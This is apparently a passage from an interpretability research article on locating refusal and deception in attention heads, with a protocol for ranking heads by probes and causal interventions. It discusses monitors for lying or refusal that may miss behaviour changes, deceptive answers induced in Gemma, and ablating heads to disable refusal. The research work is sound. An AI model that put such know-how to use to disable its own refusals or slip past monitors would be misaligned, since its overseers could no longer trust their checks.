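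In their own experiment, for example, the researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively. When they removed 16 features that ranked high on both of their lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. The features clearly affected the answers. They might represent whether the statement is true, as the researchers believe, but a general preference for the word "True" could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with different answer words would help distinguish these explanations.

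### Is decodability enough for monitoring?

A monitor can be useful even if the heads it reads don't affect the model's output. So there is a good argument that decodability is enough when the monitor detects a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, and its test data resemble what users will send.

The argument is weaker for a monitor of behaviour. In the Gemma experiment, removing 16 features that only the probe relied on shifted the probe's reading by 24% and changed 6% of answers. Removing the 16 shared features shifted the reading by 5% but changed about 12% of answers. The size of a shift in the reading therefore does not reliably show how much behaviour has changed. Removing features is an artificial change, but further training can also weaken the link between the reading and behaviour, as it did in the three versions of Llama-3-8B that refused at different rates.

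Someone who builds a monitor for lying or refusal should vary the behaviour while keeping the request the same, and check that the monitor's output changes with the behaviour. A monitor that reads only a few heads may also miss changes elsewhere that alter the model's output, as Wang and Veitch's optimised edits at random heads did.

### What does it mean to locate a behaviour?

Wang and Veitch also argue that researchers need to say what they want a location for. The evidence favours this, because the best location differs with the purpose. For example, Hase and colleagues found a mismatch between causal tracing and fact editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) when they looked at individual facts instead of averages.

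Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, editing a fact in an MLP's weights by a common method is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction of the MLP's activity. Such an intervention can act through a dormant route, so the edit may work in a layer that does not store the fact.

For attention heads, "where is refusal?" is several questions. To disable refusal, a researcher needs to find heads whose joint removal stops it. To strengthen it, they need a place where a small edit works without side effects. To explain an ordinary refusal, they need evidence about the signals that heads send in unedited runs. They may find different heads for each goal, and these results would not contradict each other.

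### A protocol for ranking heads both ways

The design below ranks all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter chat model for refusal. With other labels, it would also suit lying or sycophancy.

1. Write down the purpose of the ranking, the claim it is meant to support, and the result that would refute that claim. Do this before looking at any scores.

2. Collect four groups of prompts: harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, harmless requests that it refuses, and harmless requests that it answers. Match them as closely as possible in topic and wording. The question about killing a Python process belongs in the third group if the model refuses it.

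3. Split the prompts into four parts by topic and template, so that near-copies never fall in different parts. Use the first part to train probes and compute averages, the second to rank heads, and the third to choose group sizes and steering strengths. Open the fourth only for the final results. With 400 independent prompts in the second part and balanced classes, the best of 1,024 useless heads would still reach about 58% probe accuracy by luck, so differences in rank below that level mean little.

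4. Train two linear probes on each head's output, one for harm and one for refusal. Compare them with a classifier that sees only features of the text, such as length and topic words. Then shuffle the labels and repeat the whole ranking to see how high the top heads score by chance.

5. Intervene on each head alone, on the same prompts and at the same tokens that the probes use. Mean-ablate it, patch it from refused prompts into answered ones, and patch it in the opposite direction. If full patching is too expensive, use attribution patching first, then fully patch the top 100 heads and 100 random others to find out what the estimate missed.

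6. Intervene on groups of 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads. Include the top heads by each score, heads that are high on both, and heads that are high on only one. Compare each group with at least 20 random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. Group tests matter because single heads can all seem useless. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction for each head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, no head could change the model's prediction alone, including two that earlier work had found important. Those two together reached almost 20%, and the layer's combined attention output reached about 48%.

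7. If patching a group has an effect but ablating it does not, test for backups by ablating further groups or holding later heads at their normal outputs.

8. Before claiming that a head carries the decision to refuse, patch its output into a different request. As controls, use source prompts that lead to the same decision as the target, and source prompts whose replies begin with the same words but lead to a different decision. Include a positive control in which some known signal does override the target's decision. If the positive control fails, treat the test as uninformative, not as a negative result.

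9. Measure both the logit difference and the full replies, and have someone grade the replies without knowing which heads were changed. Quirke's leading arithmetic head in Qwen shows why both are needed. By log-probability, ablating it hurt arithmetic more than any other family. By the answers the model actually generated, it spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic questions but as many as 10.0% in a comparison family. Check fluency and unrelated tasks too, and never judge heads only by the probe that selected them.

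10. Publish every head's scores, including the sign of each causal effect. Give the overlap between the rankings beside the overlap expected from depth alone and the agreement of each ranking with itself on new data. Compute confidence intervals by resampling topics, since prompts on one topic are not independent. If steering uses a learned vector, report the effect of patching the head's whole output beside it.

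11. Report failures with the same care. In one of Quirke's tests, steering Qwen towards a different arithmetic operation succeeded in 0 of 32 trials, which still allows a true success rate of up to 10.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 trials without a success.

12. State the assumptions behind each causal claim, as *Position* (2026) urges after an audit of ten interpretability papers. For a head ranking, these include the assumption that the replacement output is a fair stand-in for the head's absence and that no backup hides the effect. Name the experiment that tested each assumption, or say that none did.
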